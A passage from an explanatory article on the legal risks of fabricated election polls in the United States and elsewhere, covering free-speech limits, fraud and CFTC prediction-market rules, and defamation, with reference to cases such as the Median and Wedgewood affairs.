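Laws against false polls could also suppress honest ones, which can be badly wrong, as they were in the Michigan and Wisconsin primaries. A law that punished inaccurate polls would discourage pollsters from publishing surprising results, which are the most useful when they are right. In Brazil, candidates and parties can ask a court to suspend a registered poll, so a losing candidate can try to block an honest one. A safer law would punish publishers only for lying about how they got their figures.

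In December 2024 Donald Trump sued the pollster Ann Selzer and the Des Moines Register under Iowa's consumer fraud law over her final poll. The poll, based on interviews with 808 likely voters, had put Harris three points ahead in Iowa, which Trump won by 13. Even if such a suit fails, the cost of defending it could persuade a small pollster not to publish.

Polling rules are harder to enforce against anonymous and foreign publishers. The authorities can punish a known polling firm for breaking a registration rule, but they must first find whoever runs an anonymous site. A forger who hid the kind of web records that exposed Median's owner, or who lived in a country that would not cooperate, might never face a court. In such cases, requiring newspapers and candidates to check a poll before repeating it may work better than penalizing the forger.

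### Who could be liable in the United States

No federal law specifically prohibits inventing an election poll, and a general ban would face constitutional problems. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and most of the justices rejected the idea that a statement loses constitutional protection just because it is false. Federal appeals courts later struck down Ohio and Minnesota laws against false campaign statements.

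Lies about how to vote are easier to prosecute than false polls, whose readers still know how to vote and are free to do so. Even so, such prosecutions can fail. In 2023 a jury convicted Douglass Mackey of conspiring against people's right to vote after he posted images telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2025 because prosecutors had not proved that he joined a conspiracy.

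Someone who takes money for a fake poll faces more legal risk. Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property by deception, so a person who raised donations for a poll and then invented the results, which Wedgewood denies doing in Nebraska, could face charges. A client who pays for interviews that never took place can also sue, as Daily Kos sued Research 2000.

Faking electoral momentum could also break the rules of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates prediction markets and prohibits deception in connection with the contracts it oversees. A trader who planted an invented poll to profit from the price change would be the clearest target for enforcement. The rule covers reckless as well as intentional deception, and a small profit would be no defence.

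Prakash's case is harder because Kalshi found no bets by him on the races whose polls he had faked. A separate provision of the Commodity Exchange Act makes it a crime to knowingly send false market reports that tend to affect a commodity's price, even if the sender never trades on them. It is unclear whether a court would treat an election poll as such a report. Michigan Public reported that the CFTC and the Justice Department had not responded to requests for comment on the Median affair and that California's attorney general had declined to comment.

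Regulators could also restrict election betting markets. Amanda Fischer of Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, told Michigan Public that existing law prohibits betting on elections as contrary to the public interest. A federal judge rejected a version of this argument in 2024, when the CFTC tried to block Kalshi's contracts on control of Congress. Kalshi now bars campaign staff from betting on their own races, which addresses betting on inside information but does not stop an outsider from planting a false poll.

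Candidates and newspapers that repeat a false poll in good faith face little legal risk. New York's election rules go further than most by requiring a candidate who releases a poll to file details such as who commissioned it and how many people took part. A similar rule in California might have led Bass's campaign to question Median about its figures before promoting them.

A candidate harmed by a false poll would have difficulty winning damages. A claim that a candidate has little support is not normally defamatory, and American public figures who sue for defamation must prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. Wedgewood's confession would help Mallory McMorrow prove that it knew its June poll was false, but she would still have to show that the poll drove her donors away when genuine polls also showed her far behind.
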